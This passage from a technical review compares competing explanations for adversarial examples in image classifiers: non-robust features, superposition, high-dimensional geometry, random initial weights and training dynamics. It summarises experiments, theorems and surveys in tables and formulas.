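| Papyan and colleagues | 300–350 epochs; momentum, weight decay, batch normalisation | DeepFool distance | Margins grow |
| Lyu and Li | 10,000 epochs on MNIST; gradient descent on small batches | Normalised margin | Grows slowly |
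| Humayun and colleagues | Up to 200,000 steps for the ResNet-18; Adam, no batch normalisation | Mostly PGD | Robustness rises |
| Walker and colleagues | 36,000 steps; a variant of Adam with weight decay | AutoAttack at 4/255 | Robustness falls |
| Fahradyan and colleagues | Adam, no batch normalisation | AutoAttack at small limits | Robustness rises |

Training length explains some of the disagreement. On CIFAR-10, 200,000 steps are roughly 250 to 2,000 epochs with batches of 64 to 512 images, the range Humayun and colleagues tried. Mickisch and colleagues trained for 40 epochs, so they may have stopped before a late recovery could begin, although they say the trend continued when they trained for longer. Walker and colleagues' training set was so small that their run lasted 9,000 epochs, and robustness still declined.

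Margins or robustness rose late in fully connected networks, residual networks and transformers, with no clear pattern by architecture. The effect of normalisation depends on the kind. Fahradyan and colleagues' transformers kept layer normalisation, which rescales each example separately, and still showed delayed robustness. None of these studies compared optimisers while holding everything else fixed, so Adam's part in the late gains is unknown.

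The literal version of stalling, in which the boundary stops moving once it has passed the training images, doesn't fit any of these histories. The slow version fits Lyu and Li's results and perhaps Papyan and colleagues', but margins that grow so slowly don't protect ordinary networks at the usual perturbation limits. The slow version also can't explain why some networks lose margin.

The modified version, in which confidently classified images stop holding the boundary away while others pull it closer, fits the shrinking margins best. It could also explain why margins sometimes recover after training error reaches zero, since few misclassified images then remain to pull the boundary towards the others. It fits Mickisch and colleagues' MNIST network less well, because the margins there kept shrinking when hardly any mistakes were left. A direct test would follow the same images through training,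 remove the misclassified ones from the batches partway through, and see whether the margins of the others stopped shrinking.

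## Rival explanations: features, superposition and dimension

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples exploit useful patterns the network correctly learned, rather than defects in its boundary caused by stalled or misdirected training. Images contain faint patterns that predict the label well, and training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them. An attacker can reverse such a pattern with a change too small for people to see.

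### Useful patterns that break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \, f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ for each image:

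$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y \, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature, in their sense, meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose each of the 3,072 values in an image is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus 0.05 for one class or minus 0.05 for the other. A single value identifies the class only 52 per cent of the time. The sum of all the values identifies it 99.7 per cent of the time, because the 0.05 shifts add up while much of the noise cancels. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.1 towards the other class, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the sum gives the wrong class 99.7 per cent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity argument also relies on many small changes adding up, but in this example the direction in which the classifier is sensitive comes from the data.

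This gives boundary tilting a different cause. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two normally distributed classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate boundary is perpendicular to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which puts a large weight on directions in which the data barely vary. If the means are $(1, 0.1)$ and $(-1, -0.1)$, and the standard deviations along the two axes are 1 and 0.01, the nearest centroid classifier is right 84 per cent of the time and its boundary is 1.005 from each mean. The most accurate classifier is almost never wrong, but its boundary is only 0.1 from each mean.

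Tanay and Griffin would count the resulting adversarial examples as type 1, because the tilt improves accuracy. They attributed the vulnerability of deep networks to overfitting, which produces type 2 examples. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, better regularisation can't remove all of the tilt without making the network less accurate.

### Learning from wrong labels

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network and used it to build a new training set. They chose a target class for each training image, perturbed the image with 100 steps of PGD so that the network assigned it to that class, and gave it the target label. A picture that still looked like a cat might now be labelled "dog". They then trained a fresh network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

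They chose the targets in two ways, either at random or by moving every class to the next one on the list. The $\ell_2$ limits were 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine categories. These are the accuracies on clean test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
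| Adversarial images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. In the CIFAR-10 version, every cat is labelled "deer", so a network that learned from the visible animal would call clean cats deer. The new network gave the correct answer for 43.7 per cent of test images and the shifted one, such as "deer" for a cat, for 16.2 per cent. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the new network gave the correct answer for 5.8 per cent and the shifted one for 65.5 per cent.

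A boundary that tilts purely by accident would not produce this result. In the worked example of tilting, the second coordinate is zero for every real data point. A new classifier could learn from adversarial examples to rely on that coordinate, but this would not help it classify clean data. At least some perturbations must therefore carry information about real images. It is less certain that this information consists of predictive patterns, because Shamir and colleagues' dimpled manifold model explains the result by the position of the boundary alone.

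### Removing features from the data

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to filter non-robust features out of CIFAR-10. They recorded how the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to each training image. For each one, they then altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same response, and gave the altered image the training image's label. Features that network did not respond to came from the unrelated image, so they no longer predicted the label.

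Standard training on these images gave a partly robust network:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, $\ell_2$ limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

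*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) uses this result to answer explanations that blame one component of training. Batch normalisation, gradient descent and the residual architecture were all present when the network became more robust, so none of them makes networks equally vulnerable on every dataset. But adversarial training determined what the new images contained, so the experiment shows that a dataset can pass on robustness without showing whether anyone could find the right features without adversarial training. The attacks were also all gradient-based, though running PGD for up to 2,500 steps barely changed the result.

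Non-robust features could simply explain why attacks transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data should learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. When the same architectures were given ordinary training instead, those that had learned more from the next-class images were also easier to fool with attacks made for the ResNet-50.

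### Objections to the feature account

With random targets, the new network may have learned from robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label, but pushing each image slightly towards its target restores a small correlation. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the random-target images. It reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, which is a lower bound on the leakage because a more complex classifier might extract more. On the next-class images, the same method gave 6.81 per cent, worse than guessing. Goh therefore accepted that non-robust features could explain most of the next-class result.

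Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that new networks couldn't learn from. The attack fooled one ResNet-18 while keeping the images correctly classified by ten others, by minimising

$$\text{loss}(f, x, \text{target}) + \text{average of } \text{loss}(f_i, x, \text{true class}),$$

where $f$ is the network under attack and the $f_i$ are the other ten. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment, with limits of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 2.5 for $\ell_2$:

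| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a freshly trained network | New network's correct answers | Its shifted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. The learning results are harder to interpret because Nakkiran's loss also pushes each cat image toward stronger "cat" predictions from ten networks. The training set therefore contains extra evidence for "cat" under the label "deer", which could produce shifted answers even if the perturbation also contained useful features of deer.

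Engstrom and colleagues replied that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that a new network learned nothing from the examples that failed to transfer, as their explanation of transfer predicts. Their further argument, that networks rely more on the non-robust patterns than on the visible ones, depends on the attack. It holds for their own images, but under Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ PGD the new network gave more shifted answers than correct ones.

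Nakkiran also showed that vulnerability can arise without any fragile pattern in the data. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can tolerate $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.9 on this task. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, and a perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. This is the overfitting that Tanay and Griffin described, in a deep network.

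Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every dataset has features that meet it. In the example of tilting, the score $x_1 + x_2 \tan d$ meets it because the score predicts the label but is easily changed by small perturbations. Yet this score is a mixture of the robust first coordinate, which provides all its predictive power, and the useless second one, which causes all its fragility. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such mixtures, and rely on the next-class experiment to rule them out as the whole explanation. An attack on a mixture would change only its useless part, so the new network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label.

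Another critic, Eric Wallace, saw the wrong-label result as a form of distillation, in which a new network copies an old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the new network can't be copying weights, because the result holds across architectures, and that any features it copies must be good enough to classify real images. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network can learn from that wrong label that frogs often appear on green backgrounds.

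Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how useful non-robust features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they tested the features in networks trained without labels to compare images, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. Non-robust features were of little use in these networks, while robust features transferred well between the training methods. The researchers therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts that suit one way of training. They also found that networks trained without labels on robust features alone were still largely vulnerable to AutoAttack, so removing non-robust features from the dataset isn't always enough to make a network robust.

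### How overlapping features interfere

Researchers who study how networks work internally use "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as fur or a wheel, that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space. A layer with 500 units has at most 500 perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than 500 features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Few features are present in any one image, so the overlaps usually do little harm.

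Let feature $i$ have strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, so that the layer's activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. A later layer can measure feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto its direction:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features.

A network can represent three features in a plane as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −0.5. If the first feature has strength 1 and the others are absent, the measured strengths are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers the original strengths.

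Now suppose that the next layer treats the first feature as present when its measured strength is above 0.5. An attacker can raise the second and third features to 0.5 each, which lowers the measured strength of the first to 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, although its true strength is still 1. If the attacker also weakens the first feature, changing each of the three strengths by 0.25 produces the same reduction. If the three directions were perpendicular, changing the other two features would not affect the measured strength of the first, and the attacker would have to halve its true strength.

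The effect grows slowly with the number of features. If $k$ directions are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, each measurement becomes $\sqrt{k/m}$ times as steep, and the shortest perturbation of the strengths shrinks by the same factor. That factor is 1.22 for three features in two dimensions and 2.2 for 100 features in 20. Superposition in a single layer can therefore reduce the margin tenfold only if the layer holds about 100 features per dimension. With fewer features per dimension, a reduction that large has to build up over several layers.

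Overlap can also be harmless, as when the network only has to name the strongest of the three features. Each measured strength is 1.5 times the true one minus half the total of all three. This preserves their order, so no perturbation can fool the network without changing which feature is strongest.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes vulnerability, an idea that Elhage and others had raised in 2022. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct all 100. When features are rarely present, training packs more of them into the same 20 units. They trained 30 such networks, varying each feature's chance of being present from 100 to 10 per cent. They attacked each network with a single gradient step, a tenth as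 long as the average input, and measured how much the reconstruction error grew.

Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Vulnerability dropped markedly where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so it depends on how the features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

Adversarial training reduced superposition in networks trained on equally sparse features. In two networks that Gorton and Lewis compared closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the vulnerable one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so something else had changed too.

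The toy experiments provide causal evidence that superposition affects vulnerability and that vulnerability affects superposition. In testing the first effect, Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by changing how often features occurred, which also changed the test data. They argue that the change in test data should have made networks with more superposition look less vulnerable, not more. They also measured reconstruction error rather than wrong labels.

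In ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing robustness changes superposition, because nobody has a method for setting the amount of superposition in a real network. They compared a standard ImageNet network with three adversarially trained ones. To measure superposition indirectly, they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time, and compared the reconstruction errors. The more robust the network, the lower the error for a given number of active features. They infer that adversarial training had reduced superposition, and say they can think of no other explanation.

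Robust networks may respond to less of the image. Their activations would then be simpler and easier to reconstruct, even if their features overlapped just as much. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, which is consistent with a loss of information.

Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last of the network's four stages, the average number of active features rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under FGSM. An attack on many overlapping features should produce the PGD increase, but an autoencoder might also use more features to represent any activations unlike those it was trained on.

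### Shared geometry and transfer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task in which they could compute the correct class after any perturbation. Each input contains separate pieces of evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network must compress the evidence into $m$ dimensions before classifying the input.

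If $W$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_t$ are the directions along which the network reads the current and target classes, the best $\ell_2$ perturbation is proportional to

$$W^{\mathsf T}(w_t - w_j).$$

PGD's perturbations were close to this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Agreement was almost inevitable, because the formula is the gradient of the logit gap and PGD follows gradients.

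Stevinson and colleagues got stronger evidence by varying the amount of compression. When there were as many dimensions as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any perturbation size they tried. Robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed. In this task, then, superposition is enough to cause vulnerability.

Their experiment on transfer is equally direct. If two networks arrange their features at the same angles, the overlaps are the same and so are the best attacks, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the angles through the data, by changing which pieces of evidence tended to occur together. They then compared 45 pairs of networks with different random seeds in each condition:

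| Evidence in the training data | Arrangement across seeds | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Highly variable | 5% |
| Correlated in pairs | Partly constrained | 33% |
| Correlated across all classes in a ring | Nearly identical | 98% |

Networks trained on separate halves of the same dataset learn from the same correlations, so this mechanism could explain why attacks transfer between them. It also fills a gap in the feature account by giving a reason why two networks should be sensitive to the same combinations of patterns.

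The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. For each successful attack, they measured how far the perturbation pushed the logits of classes that were neither the original nor the target, and compared this with the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten.

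This correlation mostly reflects side effects. The logits are projections of the same activations, so moving those activations from "truck" towards "car" must also change the logits of any class whose direction overlaps with the difference. That doesn't show that the overlap is why a tiny change in the pixels moved the activations so far. The attacks in the sample had also succeeded with ten dimensions, where the overlaps predicted little.

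Strong weight decay had a similar effect to a narrow layer. As it reduced the activations' effective dimensionality from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues warn that ordinary regularisation might therefore create vulnerability. But Tanay and Griffin had found that weight decay made LeNet harder to fool, and the rising correlation doesn't show that the transformers became easier to fool. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and expect other weaknesses to matter more in some networks.

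### Why a few errors can be close to everything

Another family of explanations is based on dimension. In a high-dimensional space, a small set of errors can be near almost every point, so adversarial examples can arise without fragile patterns or crowded layers. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3. The network had to classify points by which sphere they came from.

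A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors with a version of PGD that returned the point to the sphere after every step, so the true answer never changed. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

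The reason is concentration of measure. The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates on the unit sphere add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. When $n$ is large, nearly all points are therefore close to the equator, whichever direction we call "up". Errors would be as far as possible from everything else if they formed a cap around one pole. But there is so little area near the pole that even a cap containing 1 per cent of the sphere reaches almost to the equator.

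Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for an error rate $\mu$, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The bound applies to every classifier. It gives these distances for a sphere of radius 1:

| Dimensions | 1 error in 100 | 1 error in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.104 | 0.23 |
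| 3,072 | 0.042 | 0.094 |
| 150,528 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

Cutting the classifier's error rate by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the distance to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. The measured distances were close to the largest that the error rates allowed, so nothing was especially wrong with the shape of the networks' decision boundaries.

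However, the bound applies only to a classifier that makes errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited data, it learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most of its 500 axes. The mistakes along different axes averaged out for a typical point, but an attacker could cause an error by moving the point along the axes with the worst mistakes.

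Training could also create these errors. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the simpler network from a perfect solution, the average loss fell while the loss on the worst points rose, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. In high dimensions, even a tiny error rate can leave nearly every point close to an error, but the training objective determined whether this network had any errors.

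### Do real images fit the theorems?

Later theorems dropped the spheres and made vulnerability look inevitable for any classifier. In a well-known version by Shafahi and others, images fill a cube with sides of length 1, and no point has a probability density above $U$ for its class. If the classifier gives a class less than half of the cube, a random image from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least

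$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

For images spread evenly over the cube, $U$ is 1. A perturbation of length 1 is then enough for more than 99 per cent of them, however many pixels they have.

Real images occupy only part of the cube. If a class uses only half the range of each value in a CIFAR-10 image, its density is $2^{3072}$, and the guarantee is vacuous for any perturbation shorter than about 26, nearly half the cube's diagonal.

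Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested both the assumption and the predicted trend in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026). They shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixels but not the subjects. The share of pixel space that each class occupied shrank exponentially as resolution rose. Robust classifiers can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this way, but the concentration doesn't guarantee that they exist.

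Adversarial examples nevertheless became easier to make as resolution rose. Across a range of architectures, including some designed for robustness, a given success rate required less distortion at higher resolutions. Forcing a particular wrong label required only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and the difference narrowed as resolution increased. The theorems therefore predict a real trend but don't explain it.

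Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry combined with the distribution of images, or the architecture of the networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had seen a similar trend when they enlarged images by copying pixels, which adds no information, and this suggests that architecture and initialisation play a part. Real detail could add to the effect, because a sharper photograph contains more fine patterns for a network to use. Salvatore and colleagues' theory of exponential misalignment is also about dimension, but it concerns the inputs that a network accepts rather than the distribution of images.

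Dimension better explains why random noise so rarely causes errors. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and in the typical pair about 90 per cent of test images had an adversarial example. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. When the perturbations were up to twice as long as the successful attack, only 0.17 per cent of the images were misclassified even once. When they were up to ten times as long as the attack, 40.57 per cent were.

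### Networks with random weights

A network can also be vulnerable before it has learned anything. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (February 2026), Daniely and Mehalel proved this for convolutional networks with random weights. For any fixed input with entries between −1 and 1, a single gradient step changes the network's answer with probability at least 0.95 over the choice of weights. The step has a constant length that depends on the architecture but not on the number of inputs.

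If most entries of an input $x$ are well away from zero, its length $\|x\|$ grows as $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of entries. The perturbation is then of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{N}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2 per cent of the image's length, multiplied by the unspecified constant. No general result could guarantee a much smaller perturbation, because even a random linear classifier needs one of that order.

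The theorem requires several conditions:

- The network has two classes and Gaussian weights at the usual scale for initialisation.
- Its depth is fixed, the image has enough positions, and the number of channels doesn't grow too much from one layer to the next.
- Its activation function is smooth. This excludes the ReLU but allows smooth versions of it.

The proof uses the same ratio as the margin estimate in the first section. With high probability, the output at the chosen input has a size of at most some constant $a$. The gradient there has a length of at least $C$, and it changes by no more than $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Following the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output by at least

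$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3},$$

which is more than enough to reverse its sign. Most of the work lies in showing that the random convolutions neither flatten the gradient nor let it change quickly.

Earlier theorems established similar results for fully connected networks, including some with ReLUs. A 2025 theorem also covered convolutional networks, but it allowed longer perturbations and gave no way to find them.

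These results weaken any account in which training has to bring the boundary close to the data, as in the dimpled manifold model, because the boundary is usually close from the start. Mickisch and colleagues likewise found that margins were tiny before training and jumped after the first epoch. The results also show that a network can be vulnerable without having learned any predictive features, robust or not.

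Standard training may still be to blame for failing to remove a weakness already present in the random starting weights, because adversarial training starts from the same kind of weights and ends with much larger margins. Melamed and colleagues described one such failure, in which weights that the data never affect keep their random starting values.

However, random weights can't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks with independent random weights have unrelated gradients, so a perturbation made for one should usually affect the other no more than random noise would.

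## Why researchers have not settled on one explanation

Random starting weights, faint patterns in the data, crowded features and slow training can each make a network vulnerable, and experiments or proofs support each explanation. Some contradict one another, but many are compatible because they describe different parts of the same quantity.

### Different parts of one formula

The first-order estimate of an image's distance from the decision boundary was

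$$\text{margin} \approx \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_2},$$

where $g$ is the gap between the correct class's logit and a rival's. Proximity, the claim that the boundary lies close to the data, describes the margin itself. The uncertainty account is about the logit gap above the line. Stalling is about the training process that set both the gap and the gradient.

All three explanations could be right about the same network. Suppose an image has a gap of 2 and a gradient of length 20, so its margin is about 0.1. Paiton and colleagues would measure the margin, Cubuk and colleagues would point to the gap, and Rozsa and colleagues would say that the image stopped influencing training too early.

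Most of the remaining accounts concern the gradient in the denominator. It has one part of length 3, along directions in which natural images vary a lot, and another of length 19.8, along all the other directions. The squares of these lengths add up to about 400, so the total length is about 20. Without the second part, the margin would be 0.67 instead of 0.1.

Researchers have proposed at least three sources for that second part: random starting weights that training never changed (Melamed and colleagues), accidental differences that help a network fit wrong labels (Tanay and Griffin), and faint patterns that do predict the label (Ilyas and colleagues). Measuring the gradient of a finished network can't distinguish these sources, but they have different consequences. Leftover random weights should differ from one random seed to the next. A tilt caused by wrong labels should disappear when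 the labels are clean. A new network should be able to learn the faint predictive patterns, and should lose accuracy without them. Each source has some experimental support, so much of the disagreement is about how much each contributes in large networks, which nobody has measured.

### Where the accounts conflict

Mickisch and colleagues measured margins that shrank during training, which conflicts with the idea that training literally stalls. The stalling explanation could hold only for other training runs, or in a modified form in which images the network already classifies confidently stop affecting the decision boundary, so the remaining images can shift it closer to them.

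Daniely and Mehalel proved that, for most convolutional designs, random networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. This conflicts with theories in which training creates the weakness, such as the dimpled manifold model, but not with theories in which training fails to remove it.

The overfitting and useful-feature explanations make opposite predictions about accuracy. If the tilt comes from overfitting, some other classifier is at least as accurate and less vulnerable. If it comes from useful patterns, making a classifier less vulnerable lowers its accuracy. The most robust networks are less accurate on clean images, which seems to favour the feature explanation. But Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem that, for simple Gaussian data, robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning, and the gap grows with the number of inputs. The lost accuracy could therefore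 reflect a shortage of data, in which case it is weak evidence about which patterns the network had to give up.

The dispute over linearity is partly about whether the word means exactly linear or almost linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for finding exactly where a network switches from one linear formula to another along a straight path. Normal images and their FGSM versions lay in different linear regions, and paths in the FGSM direction crossed more region borders than paths in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linearity account. But Goodfellow and colleagues had seen logits change almost linearly along FGSM paths.

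Both observations can be correct, because the number of borders doesn't determine how far a path bends. A function whose slope alternates between 0.99 and 1.01 across 50 borders is nearly straight, while one whose slope changes from 1 to −1 at a single border is not. Border counts show that an image and its adversarial version don't share one linear formula, but the network can still be close to linear. Salvatore and colleagues raise a better objection. PGD works much better than FGSM, but its extra steps would gain nothing if networks were linear enough.

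### The accounts against the facts

The table compares each explanation with the five facts from the first section. "Yes" means the explanation predicts the fact, "open" means it leaves the fact unexplained, and "no" means it gets the fact wrong.

| Explanation | Tiny changes suffice | Nearly every image | Random noise rarely works | Attacks transfer | Linear models too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
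| Low-probability pockets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | No |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boundary tilting through overfitting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes |
| Freedom off the data manifold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | Open |
| Near ties between the top answers | Open | No | Open | Open | Yes |
| Evolutionary stalling | Open | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| Slow or misdirected training | Open | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes |
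| Useful but fragile features | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superposition | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High-dimensional geometry | Open | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes |
| Oversized class regions | Open | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| Random starting weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Each explanation leaves some cases unexplained. Pockets cannot explain adversarial examples in a model with a flat decision boundary, because a flat boundary leaves no room for them. Predictive uncertainty does not explain why undefended networks fail on images with a large logit gap as well as on near ties. Crowding of features in a hidden layer cannot explain adversarial examples in logistic regression, which has no hidden layer. Explanations based on a network's random initial weights do not account for transfer, because attacks should seldom transfer between networks whose random weights are independent.

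The noise column does little to distinguish the accounts, because any classifier that is roughly linear near its data resists random noise. Transfer distinguishes them better, because only the linearity, features and superposition accounts give a reason why two separately trained networks should be vulnerable in the same directions.

Predicting all five facts isn't enough to settle the matter. The linearity account predicts adversarial examples where there are none, since Tanay and Griffin built a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. The feature account predicts all five facts, but it doesn't explain networks that are vulnerable before they have learned any features, or the attacks that Nakkiran designed to fool only one network.

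The result also depends on which facts are on the list. Gorton and Lewis chose six:

- adversarial examples exist in essentially all neural networks;
- the perturbations look like noise;
- attacks transfer;
- adversarial training is expensive and lowers accuracy;
- robust networks are easier to interpret;
- networks can learn from adversarial images with wrong labels.

They think superposition could explain every adversarial phenomenon they know of. Four of their six facts are not in the table above, and their list leaves out the adversarial examples found in linear models, which superposition explains worst. Researchers have not agreed on a list of facts to explain, so they cannot compare explanations by how many of them each one covers.

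### How the surveys divide the field

Surveys present the main theories differently. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls the cause an open question and contrasts the view that classifiers are too linear with the view that they are too inflexible. Akhtar and Mian's 2018 survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, gives boundary tilting its own heading and puts uncertainty and stalling together under the next one. Those two explanations have little in common, since uncertainty concerns the scores of a finished network and stalling concerns which images influence its training.

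Akhtar and Mian also suggested that researchers disagree because their explanations usually fit what they saw while attacking or defending their own networks, but often fail to generalise. The linearity account, for instance, explains FGSM very well.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a shift in focus from linearity to the entropy of a network's outputs, and so presents uncertainty as the leading explanation. By then, Cubuk and colleagues had already removed from their abstract the claim that uncertainty was the primary cause.

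*A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision* (Xu, Lu and Wang, 2025) has a table of four hypotheses, the newest from 2018: low-probability regions, linearity, examples that lie off the data manifold, and the complicated geometry of that manifold. The table omits predictive uncertainty, stalled training and non-robust features. Xu and colleagues wanted to cover classic and representative work concisely and left some papers out on purpose, so an omission doesn't mean that they rejected the idea. It does suggest that neither predictive uncertainty nor stalled training became a standard explanation.

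Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025) reach a firmer conclusion in another survey from the same year, *A decade of adversarial examples*. They blame the way people train neural networks. They argue that human vision withstands these perturbations, so a robust way of classifying the images must exist. Large enough networks can approximate any reasonable function, so they could in principle represent this one. If a network doesn't, they conclude that something went wrong in training. They even object to the word "attack", because they see the problem as bad training.

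The argument shows that robust networks are possible, but not why trained networks are vulnerable. Too little data, a poor loss function, an optimiser with the wrong bias and a badly chosen architecture all remain possible causes.

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), the sequel to Akhtar and Mian's survey, takes the opposite view. It suggests that several processes produce the vulnerability and predicts a long debate. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that no explanation was widely accepted, and Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that there was still no consensus.

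Researchers have also put much more work into attacks and defences than into causes. The 2021 survey covers more than 400 papers from six leading conferences and journals over three years. About 74 per cent of the papers from machine-learning venues dealt with defences, compared with 40 per cent from computer-vision venues, where attacks were more popular.

### Testing several causes together

Most experiments test one explanation, usually the one that the researchers favour. An exception is a set of experiments that Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, presented at the International Conference on Pattern Recognition (ICPR). They tested six hypotheses with the same attack, FGSM, and recorded both accuracy and confidence:

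| Proposed cause | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Strength of weight decay, on MNIST | Clear effect on confidence, none on accuracy |
| Probabilities must add up to 1 | Softmax replaced by a separate probability for each class, on MNIST | Lower confidence, mixed effect on accuracy |
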